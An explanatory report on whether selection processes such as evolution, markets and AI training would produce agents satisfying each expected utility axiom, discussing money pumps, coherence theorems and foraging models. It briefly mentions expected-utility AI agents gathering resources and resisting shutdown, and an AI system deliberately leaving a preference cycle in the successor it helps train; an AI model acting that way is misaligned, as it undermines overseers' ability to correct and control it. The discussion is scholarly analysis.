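# Which axioms of expected utility theory could a selection process produce in an agent?

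## The axioms, and what a selection process can see

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that fits the theory assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and ranks risky options by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, when they showed that an agent ranks options this way if and only if its preferences meet a short list of conditions, called the axioms.

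Economists have used the axioms to describe how people choose, and philosophers have defended them as requirements of rationality. Others have used them to predict what kinds of agents selection will produce. They argue that an agent that breaks the axioms will lose out to one that obeys them, so evolution, competitive markets and the training of artificial agents should all leave agents that maximize expected utility. Writers on AI safety have relied on this argument because such an agent may have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. But the argument treats the axioms together, and they are separate conditions. A selection process could eliminate violations of one axiom while leaving, or even favouring, violations of another.

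### Four conditions on preferences and one on plans

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A sure thing is a lottery with probability 1 on a single outcome. Lotteries can also be prizes in other lotteries. The notation pL + (1−p)N means a gamble that gives the agent lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise.

Write L ≿ M when the agent ranks L at least as high as M. If L ≿ M holds and M ≿ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L, in symbols L ≻ M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, L ∼ M. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between the two, L ∥ M. The four axioms constrain this relation for all lotteries L, M and N:

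- Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L. For any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so it has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
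- Continuity: if L ≻ M and M ≻ N, then M ∼ pL + (1−p)N for some p strictly between 0 and 1. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.

Authors word these conditions differently, and sometimes the difference matters. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of all four axioms as requirements of rationality, states continuity as the condition that some mixture of L and N is preferred to M and M is preferred to some other mixture, without requiring a mixture exactly as good as M. Given the other three axioms, the two versions are equivalent. Gustafsson also distinguishes several versions of independence by strength. The weakest forbids only preferring L to M while preferring the mixture containing M to the mixture containing L. This version is too weak to yield expected utility theory when combined with the other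 axioms.

Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity: it forbids only chains of strict preference that lead back to their start. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with a coffee drinker who cares only about taste, likes sweet coffee and cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. This drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity but not acyclicity, because no chain of strict preference leads back to its start.

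Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem joins the four axioms to utility. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)·u(o),

where L(o) is the probability that L gives to outcome o and the sums run over all outcomes. The preferences settle u completely apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

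One direction of the theorem follows almost immediately, since an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. They satisfy independence because mixing both lotteries with N multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p, which doesn't change its sign. They satisfy continuity because any number between two others is a weighted average of them.

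The other direction constructs u from the preferences. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, of which $3 million is the best and nothing is the worst. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This p is the outcome's utility. If the agent is indifferent between $1 million and an 80 per cent chance of $3 million, then $1 million has utility 0.8. Independence, with the other axioms, lets us replace $1 million with its equivalent gamble inside a larger lottery, so a coin flip between $1 million and nothing is as good as a 40 per cent chance of $3 million. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

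The theorem connects two descriptions of the same agent. It involves no rivals, trades or losses, so by itself it gives no reason to expect that an agent that breaks an axiom will do badly. Other arguments have to supply that reason. The main one is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it could have kept.

All four axioms concern preferences at one moment. Authors usually add a fifth condition, dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to later make the choices its earlier plan prescribed, unless it has learned something the plan did not provide for. Dynamic consistency has a close logical link with independence, but an agent can satisfy all four axioms every day and still fail to do on Tuesday what it planned on Monday.

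### Five agents with one fault each

Small examples show that an agent can satisfy some of the axioms and violate others, so it makes sense to ask which of them a selection process could produce.

An agent can violate transitivity and still satisfy completeness, independence and continuity. In Gustafsson's variation on the coffee drinker, the drinker prefers the cup with less sugar when the difference can't be tasted, and the sweeter cup when it can. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which gives the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. These preferences can be extended to lotteries over A, B and C. For any two lotteries, let a, b and c be the amounts by which the first lottery's probabilities of A, B and C exceed the second's. The agent ranks the first at least as high as the second exactly when (a−b)(b−c)(c−a) is zero or more. For A against B, the differences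 are 1, −1 and 0 and the product is 2, so the agent prefers A. The same arithmetic puts B above C and C above A. Swapping the two lotteries flips the sign of the product, so the agent can rank any two lotteries, and completeness holds. Mixing both with a third lottery shrinks a, b and c by the same factor, which leaves the sign unchanged, so independence holds. Continuity holds because the product varies smoothly with the probabilities.

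An agent's preferences can be orderly without being complete. Consider an agent with two utility functions, say one for its comfort and one for its safety. It prefers X to Y when X has the higher expected utility on both scales, is indifferent when the two options tie on both, and has a preferential gap in every other case. Its preferences are transitive and satisfy independence, since each scale does so separately. They also satisfy Gustafsson's version of continuity, but they fail the exact-match version because a mixture that matches M on one scale will usually miss it on the other. More generally, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a possibly incomplete preference relation satisfies the other standard axioms, with continuity in a suitably strong form, exactly when it can be represented as agreement among a set of utility functions.

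People who put extra weight on certainty violate independence. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now either choice might leave them with nothing and the first has the bigger prize. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options. No utility function fits both preferences, because with the utility of nothing set at zero, the first requires u($1m) to be more than half of u($3m) and the second requires it to be less than half.

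An agent can also violate independence while satisfying the other axioms. For example, an agent could replace each probability p with a weight w(p) = p/(3−2p), which equals 1 when p is 1 and falls quickly as p drops below 1. It then scores a lottery by adding the weighted chances of receiving at least $1 million, at least $2 million, and so on. The sure million scores 1 and the one-in-two chance of $3 million scores 0.75. After the mixing, the chance of $3 million scores about 0.43 and the chance of $1 million scores 0.40, so the preference reverses. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive because it gives every lottery a single number, and continuous because that number changes smoothly with the probabilities. Whether or not this pattern is rational, it is common among people. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, in which many people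 prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

A lexicographic agent, which ranks options by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties, violates continuity. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one and one to sudden death, but who will accept no risk of death for the second bar. This agent ranks options first by the probability of death, then by the expected number of candy bars. Its ranking is complete and transitive, and mixing two options with a third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change which one it prefers. But no gamble between two candy bars and death is exactly as good as one candy bar, because any chance of death makes the gamble worse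 and removing that chance makes it better.

The planner who reverses has coherent preferences at every moment. Suppose it counts a reward today at full value and any later reward at half. On Monday it considers a choice between 6 units on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, values them at 3 and 5, and plans to wait. On Tuesday the 6 units count in full and the 10 still count as 5, so it takes the 6. It maximizes the expected value of a utility function on each day and learned nothing overnight, so it violates only dynamic consistency.

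### Indifference and preferential gaps

Of these faults, incompleteness is the hardest to recognize from outside. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and an orange and an agent that has a preferential gap between them both lack a preference, and both must pick one if forced to choose. Watching them choose, even many times, will not tell the two agents apart. Gustafsson argues that if an agent satisfies expected utility theory and we relabel all its indifference as preferential gaps, changing nothing else, the new agent is no easier to exploit than the old one.

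Indifference and a preference gap differ in how they respond to a small improvement. If the apple comes with five cents, the indifferent agent will take it every time. The agent with a gap still has no preference and may still take the orange, because the five cents don't make the fruits any easier to compare. It does prefer the apple with five cents to the plain apple. Making one of the options slightly worse doesn't give it a preference between the fruits either. A large enough improvement will close the gap, and nearly everyone would take an apple with a thousand dollars over an orange.

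This small-improvement test works only if the agent's indifference is transitive. Suppose a traveller is undecided between free trips to Austin and Boston, and stays just as undecided when the Boston trip costs a dollar. The traveller may have a preferential gap. Or they may be indifferent between Austin and both versions of Boston while preferring the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar, in which case completeness holds and transitivity fails. Gustafsson notes that in the second case the traveller is open to a variation of the same money pump as an agent with gaps. Behaviour of this kind therefore shows that an axiom has failed, but not which one.

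Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them. His analogy is a pocket calculator, which stores no table of sums but can work out any sum on request. On this view, an agent can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options. It has a gap in its preferences, and so violates completeness, only if there are two options it would not rank even after comparing them.

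### What selection acts on

How often a violation leads to trouble does not matter to a philosopher who defends the axioms as requirements of rationality. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to breach a rational requirement in even one possible situation, however unlikely the agent is to meet an exploiter. He adds that his argument against cyclic preferences does not aim to show that acyclic ones are useful.

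A selection process makes some agents or policies more common than others according to how they perform, where a policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. Agents perform only in situations that occur. Suppose two animals forage in a habitat with three foods, and both choose A over B and B over C. Given a choice between A and C, the first animal would take A and the second would take C, so the second has cyclic preferences. But if A ripens in spring and C in autumn, neither animal ever faces that choice. They eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring, and the cycle can persist for as long as the seasons stay as they are. The training of a machine-learning system has the same limitation, since it adjusts the system according to what the system does on the training examples. Two agents that behave alike in every situation that occurs are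 equally fit whatever their preferences, unless the mechanism that produces the behaviour takes more resources to build or run in one of them.

Whether a behaviour violates an axiom also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic. But if staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, then staying at home counts as two different outcomes, depending on the alternative, and there is no cycle. Without some limit on redescription, no behaviour could count against any axiom. Gustafsson's limit is that two outcomes differ only if it is rational to care about the difference. For a selection process, a more modest rule seems workable, one that fixes the description of the outcomes in advance and distinguishes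 them only by differences that can affect the agent's performance.

Even when agents that satisfy an axiom come to predominate, satisfying it may not be the reason. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the relevant distinction, between selection of a trait and selection for it, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and restated it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection of a trait when the trait is correlated with fitness, so that individuals with it are fitter on average than individuals without it. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

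Sober illustrated the difference with a child's sorting toy. *From Toys to Games*, a paper on the image of natural selection as a filter, describes it as a stack of four platforms, with holes that get smaller from the top platform to the bottom one, and balls of different sizes and colours. Shaking the toy makes the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy has sorted out the green balls, and there has been selection of greenness. But there was selection for smallness only, because a large green ball would have stuck near the top and a small red one would have dropped through.

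The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that when two traits always occur together, no facts could settle which one selection is for. He also objected that there are no general laws about which traits are fitter, since neither being big nor being small is fitter in general. Sober replies to the first objection that the mechanism settles which trait selection is for, in nature as in the toy. He replies to the second that Fodor left out the environment. There is no law about size as such, but good general models state the circumstances in which a trait increases fitness. For instance, Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio shows that parents do best to produce sons and daughters in equal numbers, provided that mating is random and that sons and daughters take the same resources to rear.

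Both replies carry over to the axioms. "Does selection favour transitivity?", like "Is it fitter to be big?", has no answer until someone specifies the environment. And an axiom, like the colour green, can easily be a by-product of selection for something else. Suppose a microbe always swims towards the higher concentration of sugar. Its choices are complete and transitive because it compares places by a single number, and numbers are ordered. Selection favoured the microbe for finding sugar, and the way of finding it that took the fewest resources happened to produce an orderly ranking. Nothing in that history suggests that less orderly preferences in other parts of its life would have made the microbe less fit. A selection process produces an axiom, in the sense that matters here, only when agents become more common because they satisfy it.

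In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth proposed a research programme on the kinds of agents that selection would favour across broad classes of environments. He noted that existing coherence results are not yet results about selection, because they show only that some strategies are dominated, meaning that the agent could have followed another strategy that was better by its own preferences.

### Four questions to ask of each case

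Sober's definition of selection for a trait compares the trait with the alternatives actually present in the population. A selection process can therefore act on an axiom only if some agents satisfy it and others don't. For the process to have a lasting effect, this variation must also pass from one generation or round of training to the next.

Selection acts through behaviour, so violating the axiom must also change what the agent does in the situations that occur. In the example of the foraging animals and seasonal fruits, the violation makes no such change. If behaviour does change, the change must reduce whatever the process rewards, such as offspring, wealth or training reward. An agent may do well by that standard and badly by its own preferences, or the reverse. If a violation increases what the process rewards, the process will select against the axiom.

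The last question is whether some easier repair could prevent the loss a violation causes without removing the violation. Suppose that agents vary, and that violating the axiom changes their behaviour in a way that puts them at a disadvantage. An animal with cyclic preferences could still avoid the loss by refusing to swap food it already holds. If such a repair is easier than reorganizing the preferences, or arises earlier, agents with the repair will spread, selection for the axiom will weaken, and the violation will remain.

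Arguments about rationality and arguments about selection differ most clearly on this question. Gustafsson spends a chapter on the idea that a rational agent could escape money pumps by sticking to its plans, and he rejects each version of it. He argues that it is irrational to choose against one's present preference, or to care about a past plan for its own sake. In a selection process, however, sticking to a plan counts as a success if it lets the agent keep its money, even if the agent's reasons are poor.

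These four questions, about variation, behaviour, cost and repair, draw on Sober's distinction and on how selection works. They are this report's own analytical tool, not an established test in biology or decision theory. They can be difficult to answer for a real population, especially the last, which concerns alternatives that may not have appeared yet.

Continuity shows how quickly one of these questions can decide a case. The lexicographic agent described earlier will accept no risk of death for a second candy bar. Suppose that whenever two of its options differ in their risk of death, they differ by at least one in a million, and that no choice ever puts more than one candy bar at stake. An ordinary expected utility maximizer that counts death as bad as the loss of two million candy bars will then make exactly the same choices. For any finite list of choices, a large enough weight on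 death gives the same result. The lexicographic agent may well fare badly, since an animal that puts the smallest reduction in danger ahead of every meal will go hungry, but the maximizer will too. Both go hungry because they put so much weight on death, and selection against that weight is not selection for continuity. Gustafsson, who studies rationality rather than selection, meets a related difficulty. Continuity is the one axiom for which he finds only "almost a money-pump argument", because the exploiter has to offer chances that come arbitrarily close to zero.

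## A trader with cyclic preferences who meets an exploiter

Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap any item for one it prefers. The trader starts with A. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A and a penny, and the trader accepts. The exploiter then offers B for C and a penny, and finally A for B and a penny. The trader accepts both times and ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. Its preferences are the same as before, so the exploiter can start over.

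Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money-pump argument to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1955. Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a version in which a dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate goes by rank when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, so these preferences form a cycle. After paying $20 for each of three swaps, the candidate holds the original contract again and the dean has $60.

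The pump works only if the trader prefers each item to the one they hold by enough to make some small payment for the swap. Gustafsson assumes that every strict preference is strong enough for this. A trader who wouldn't part with even the smallest coin could go round the cycle all day without losing any money.

### How the loss depends on the number of exploiters

Let q be the chance that the trader meets an exploiter on a given day, and suppose the exploiter takes the trader round the cycle k times at c pennies a trade. The expected loss is 3kcq pennies a day. With one round at a penny a trade, the trader loses $10.95 a year if they meet an exploiter every day, and about 11 cents a year if they meet one every hundred days.

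This loss leads to selection if each trader earns w pennies a day and each type of trader multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. Cyclic traders then have a relative disadvantage of s = 3kcq/w, and the ratio of cyclic to acyclic traders shrinks by a factor of 1 − s each generation. If traders earn 1,000 pennies a day and meet an exploiter daily, s is 0.003 and the ratio halves in about 230 generations. If they meet one every hundred days, halving takes about 23,000 generations. With no exploiters, s is zero and selection doesn't change the ratio. By a rule of thumb from population genetics, selection also has little effect when s is much smaller than one divided by the size of the population. In a population of 1,000 traders who meet an exploiter every hundred days, chance would mostly determine which type prevailed.

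The limit is the same even if a single meeting ruins a cyclic trader completely. Exploiters then remove a fraction q of the cyclic traders each day, so the rate of removal also goes to zero with q.

Acyclic preferences may also reduce a trader's earnings, for example because comparing everything on a common scale takes effort. If they reduce earnings by m pennies a day, selection works against cyclic preferences only when the expected daily loss to exploiters, 3kcq, is greater than m. With one round at a penny a trade and m equal to a tenth of a penny, exploiters have to turn up more than once every 30 days on average. If they turn up less often, selection favours the cyclic traders. Exploiters get their income from cyclic traders, so they may become rarer as cyclic traders do. If q is proportional to the cyclic traders' share of the population, that share settles where 3kcq equals m, and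 a minority of cyclic traders persists.

There are reasons to expect q to be small. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that exploiters must know an agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. Exploiting cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, requires access to the mineral. Bales adds that ordinary events can sometimes have the same effect as an exploiter, by presenting choices in an unfortunate order. But such events would select only against the cycles they happen to expose.

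Without exploiters, selection can produce cyclic preferences. *The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation* (Cubitt and Sugden, 1998) modelled a population whose members repeatedly face decisions under uncertainty and revise their rules of behaviour by imitation. For choices between two options, imitation selected rules like those in regret theory, where people compare what an option yields with what the alternative would have yielded in the same circumstances. The resulting preferences may violate transitivity or independence unless the imitation meets further conditions.

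A small example shows how imitation could do this. Suppose wet, dry and mild years are equally likely. Crop A yields 3, 1 and 2 sacks in those years respectively, crop B yields 2, 3 and 1, and crop C yields 1, 2 and 3, so each averages 2 sacks. Each farmer copies whichever neighbour did better that year, ignoring the size of the difference. A beats B in two years out of three, B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often. So A spreads where farmers have only A and B, B spreads where they have only B and C, and C spreads where they have only C and A.

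### From acyclicity to transitivity

Even where exploiters are common, a money pump works only against cycles of strict preference. An agent who prefers A to B but is indifferent between A and C and between B and C violates transitivity but not acyclicity, so the pump does not work against that agent.

An exploiter could charge this agent a penny to move from B to A, but would first have to get it from A to B. The agent won't make that swap directly, and it has no reason to go by way of C. It loses nothing if it trades only for something it prefers to what it has.

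To pump this agent, the exploiter needs an extra assumption about how the agent treats options it is indifferent between. The simplest is that the agent will swap one for the other. *Money pumping*, an essay on the axiomatic approach to these arguments, builds this into its definition, which requires only that every trade be advantageous or indifferent to the agent and that at least one be advantageous. Our agent then swaps A for C, then C for B, and pays a penny to trade B for A. If it accepts each indifferent swap only half the time, the exploiter completes the circuit on a quarter of attempts.

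The exploiter doesn't need that assumption if any improvement, however small, breaks the agent's indifference. Suppose the agent would pay five pennies to have A instead of B. The exploiter offers C plus a penny for A, and then B plus a penny for C. The agent strictly prefers to make both swaps. It then pays five pennies to swap B for A, so it ends up with A again and three fewer pennies.

Gustafsson uses this second assumption in one of his arguments for transitivity. He concedes that it is a special case of transitivity, so the argument partly assumes its conclusion. His alternative relies on a dominance principle, by which one gamble is better than another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one event that might happen. He considers three gambles on the same three events:

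| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

The agent prefers G1 to G2 because G1 gives A instead of B in the first event, and the agent is indifferent between what the two gambles give in the other events. In the same way, it prefers G2 to G3 because of the third event, and G3 to G1 because of the second. One strict preference among the prizes therefore produces a cycle of strict preferences among the gambles, which an exploiter can use to run the standard money pump.

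Selection for transitivity therefore requires conditions that selection for acyclicity does not. Agents must be willing to swap when they are indifferent, or exploiters must either pay out money before making any or deal in gambles like these. A population of traders could lose all its cyclic preferences and keep its intransitive indifference for a long time afterwards.

### Traders who look ahead

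The trader in the original pump judges each offer as if it were the last. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a trader that knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards. At the third offer, holding B, it would pay to get A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A minus a payment, and it would rather keep C. So it plans to refuse the second offer and accepts only the first, because it prefers C to A.

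If the exploiter announces a fourth offer, of C for A, the trader refuses the first trade by the same reasoning. It would accept the fourth offer and end up with C, so it would refuse the third and keep B, which it prefers to C. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to C and then to B, and the trader prefers A, which it already has.

In 2000 Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works against this kind of foresight. The exploiter repeats any offer the trader refuses, up to three offers in total. The trader would accept the last offer, whatever it was, and by reasoning backwards from there it ends up paying for A after all. But this reasoning includes predictions about what the trader would do after an irrational move. A trader that has just acted irrationally may have little reason to expect its next choice to be rational, and if it doesn't expect that, the argument fails.

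Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's upfront pump avoids the problem. The exploiter first offers to let the trader keep A for a penny. If the trader refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. Any acceptance ends the dealings. The trader would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and the trader would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus a penny and B. The trader prefers A even at that price, so it pays a penny to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

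Backward reasoning recommends accepting each offer here, and accepting leaves no later choices to predict. If refusing the first offer were rational, the trader could still trust itself to choose rationally at the second, where it would take B. But it prefers A minus a penny to B, so refusing the first offer isn't rational. The argument doesn't depend on what the trader would do after a mistake. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give a pump against people who care whether the odds of a bet are known, and it doesn't depend on this either.

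The upfront pump can be ruinous. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long series of offers that starts with A for just over a million dollars, with each later offer a cent cheaper than the one before. If a one-cent difference in price never changes any preference in the cycle, however much the trader is already paying, the trader accepts the first offer.

But a trader who never looks ahead loses nothing to the upfront pump. It won't pay for the A it already holds, it refuses B because it prefers A, and it takes C for free. The upfront pump therefore works only on traders with foresight, whereas the original works only on those without it, so an exploiter has to know how its victims reason as well as what they prefer. The version with repeated offers works on both, as long as traders with foresight still trust themselves after a mistake.

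A trader could also protect itself with a rule that Gustafsson calls self-regulation. The trader avoids, where possible, any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list at the start, so it refuses to pay the penny. Gustafsson replies that the argument for paying applies to this trader as much as to any other, and he constructs a more elaborate pump, using gambles, to exploit it. Unless someone runs that pump, the trader can keep its cyclic preferences without losing the penny.

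Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) formally defines invulnerability to pumps, along with a requirement of maximal opportunism, which concerns taking opportunities as well as avoiding losses. They proved that behaviour can meet both standards while satisfying none of the usual consistency assumptions. To derive an orderly ranking of options, they needed two further conditions besides maximal opportunism. Under all these conditions, the agent's choices also satisfy the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence on which the comparison of two acts ignores any event in which they give the same result. So even if exploiters eliminated every agent they could pump, the survivors might still lack consistent preferences.

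### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no such theorems. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Leonard Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses from combinations of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

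The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible sets of circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley did not count money-pump arguments as theorems either, because they rest on assumptions that might be false.

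Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers who had argued from coherence to expected utility, replied that the missing steps were easy to supply. For transitivity, he argued that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny a trade to end up with what it started with. For completeness, he argued that if an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent shouldn't object. He relied on the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument.

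Thornley answered that the circular trades establish only acyclicity. On completeness, Thornley argued that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies by considering what it has already turned down, without ever having to act against its preferences. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but undominated, and remarked that a rock also avoids being dominated, because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent with gaps can be as powerful as you like.

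I think Thornley is right about the theorems and about the limits of the circular-trade argument. But if agents won't object to swaps they have no preference about, as Yudkowsky also assumes, then the agent who is indifferent between A and C and between B and C can be money-pumped. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether capable agents make such swaps without considering what they lead to, and neither side offered evidence about that.

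Thornley's position was also narrower than the slogan. He accepted that trying to build the most powerful agent possible might well produce something close to an expected utility maximizer. He mainly denied that money pumps make a powerful agent likely to become an expected utility maximizer if it doesn't start as one. He later became less confident that advanced AI systems would know in advance what trades they will face. Without that knowledge, foresight protects them less, and some money pumps are again a problem for agents with intransitive preferences.

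### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales divides the argument that AI systems roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks will maximize expected utility into three premises, and rejects all three. The first premise is that an exploitation argument supports every axiom. This fails for continuity, because the near-pump Gustafsson found doesn't guarantee a loss. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how such systems behave.

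Another premise is that we would learn something useful from knowing that a system behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences look cyclic, but it could be maximizing a utility function that ranks a banana now above an apple now, a carrot a moment later above a banana at that moment, and an apple later still above a carrot at that time. Redescribing the outcomes removes the cycle, as it did in the choice between home, Rome and mountaineering, so the theory yields predictions only if something limits the utility functions we can ascribe to the agent.

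The remaining premise, that such systems will avoid exploitation, is the one that concerns selection. The case for it is that developers, competition and other AI systems will all push AI to become more competent, and that being exploitable interferes with competence. Bales replies that competition hasn't removed exploitable arrangements elsewhere. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though no member does. Bales calls such considerations far from decisive. Boards may survive because such cycles rarely arise or because outsiders rarely get the chance to offer a board a circular series of deals. If so, their survival is evidence about how often exploiters appear, but it doesn't show what happens when one does.

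His stronger argument is that satisfying the axioms may not be worth the effort. It gives an agent little protection from people determined to exploit it, since they can use fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market. The effort spent on making a system's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it about finance. Exact maximization also requires more computation than is feasible if a system represents the world in fine detail. And if one AI system helps to train the next, it may have a reason to leave a cycle in its successor's preferences. Suppose the first system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor has been changed to prefer A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, even though the first system prefers C.

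Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He accepts the weaker claim that pressure for competence will push AI systems towards approximating immune agents, especially in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. With current methods, much of that pressure comes from training, so the approximation may be closest in situations that resemble the training environment.

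## Foraging animals whose best choices are intransitive

Few animals meet anyone who could exploit a cycle in their food choices, so such a cycle harms an animal only if it leads the animal to eat less or die sooner. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that an animal can have the best possible chance of survival and still choose intransitively. Biologists had reason to expect otherwise. If each food adds a fixed amount to an animal's chances of surviving and breeding, the best choice is always the food that adds more, and a cycle must include at least one mistake. This argument does not apply when the value of a food varies.

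### A forager with something to fall back on

The animal in the model has energy reserves, on a scale up to 40, and three ways of feeding, A, B and C. The options it has now, including the one it doesn't take, affect what it can expect in the future. When it has A and B, its best strategy is to take B at reserves up to 38. When it has A and C, it should take C at reserves up to 14 and A above that. So from 15 to 38 it takes B over A and A over C, and its choices form a cycle at those levels in this range where it also does best to take C over B.

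Houston and colleagues explain the result as a kind of insurance. An animal that has C available can risk feeding at A, because it can turn to C after a run of bad luck. An animal with only A and B lacks that protection, so it has to be more careful about letting its reserves fall.

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows the whole calculation. Suppose an animal will starve unless it finds one meal in the next two days. Once it has eaten, it can stay safely in its burrow. Two of three feeding patches are within reach, and the same two will be there tomorrow:

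- Patch A has no predators, but the animal finds a meal there only 20 per cent of the time.
- At patch B a predator kills it 10 per cent of the time. If it escapes, it finds a meal half the time.
- At patch C a predator kills it 5 per cent of the time. If it escapes, it always finds a meal.

An animal that is still hungry on the second day has no future to plan for. Its chance of survival is 0.20 at A, 0.45 at B and 0.95 at C, so it goes to the better of the two patches it has. On the first day it has to take the second into account:

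| Patches within reach | Survival if it starts at the first | Survival if it starts at the second | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.56 | 0.90 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.45) = 0.65 | B |
| B and C | 0.90 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.88 | 0.95 | C |
| A and C | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.96 | 0.95 | A |

Given a choice of two patches, the animal starts at B rather than A, at C rather than B, and at A rather than C. Patch C is both safer and richer than B, yet the animal starts at A only when the alternative is C. When C is available, the animal can spend a day at A trying to avoid the predators and lose nothing, since C will still be there tomorrow. A wasted day is much more dangerous when B is the only fallback.

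Selection would favour this cycle. Suppose every animal faces one of the three pairs, each equally likely, once in its life. Starting at C when A and C are in reach makes the choices transitive with the smallest loss of survival, lowering the average from about 0.854 to 0.851. By the same calculation as for the traders, the ratio of transitive to cyclic foragers then halves in about 180 generations.

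The cycle depends on a link between the patches available on the first day and those available on the second. If all three patches were always available on the second day, the animal's chance of survival would be 0.96 if it started at A, 0.95 at C and 0.88 at B, whichever pair it had on the first day. Each patch would then have a single value, so the best choices would be transitive.

If all three patches are in reach on both days, the animal starts at A, but without C it would start at B. It therefore also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that removing an option the agent didn't choose shouldn't change its choice. This condition is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

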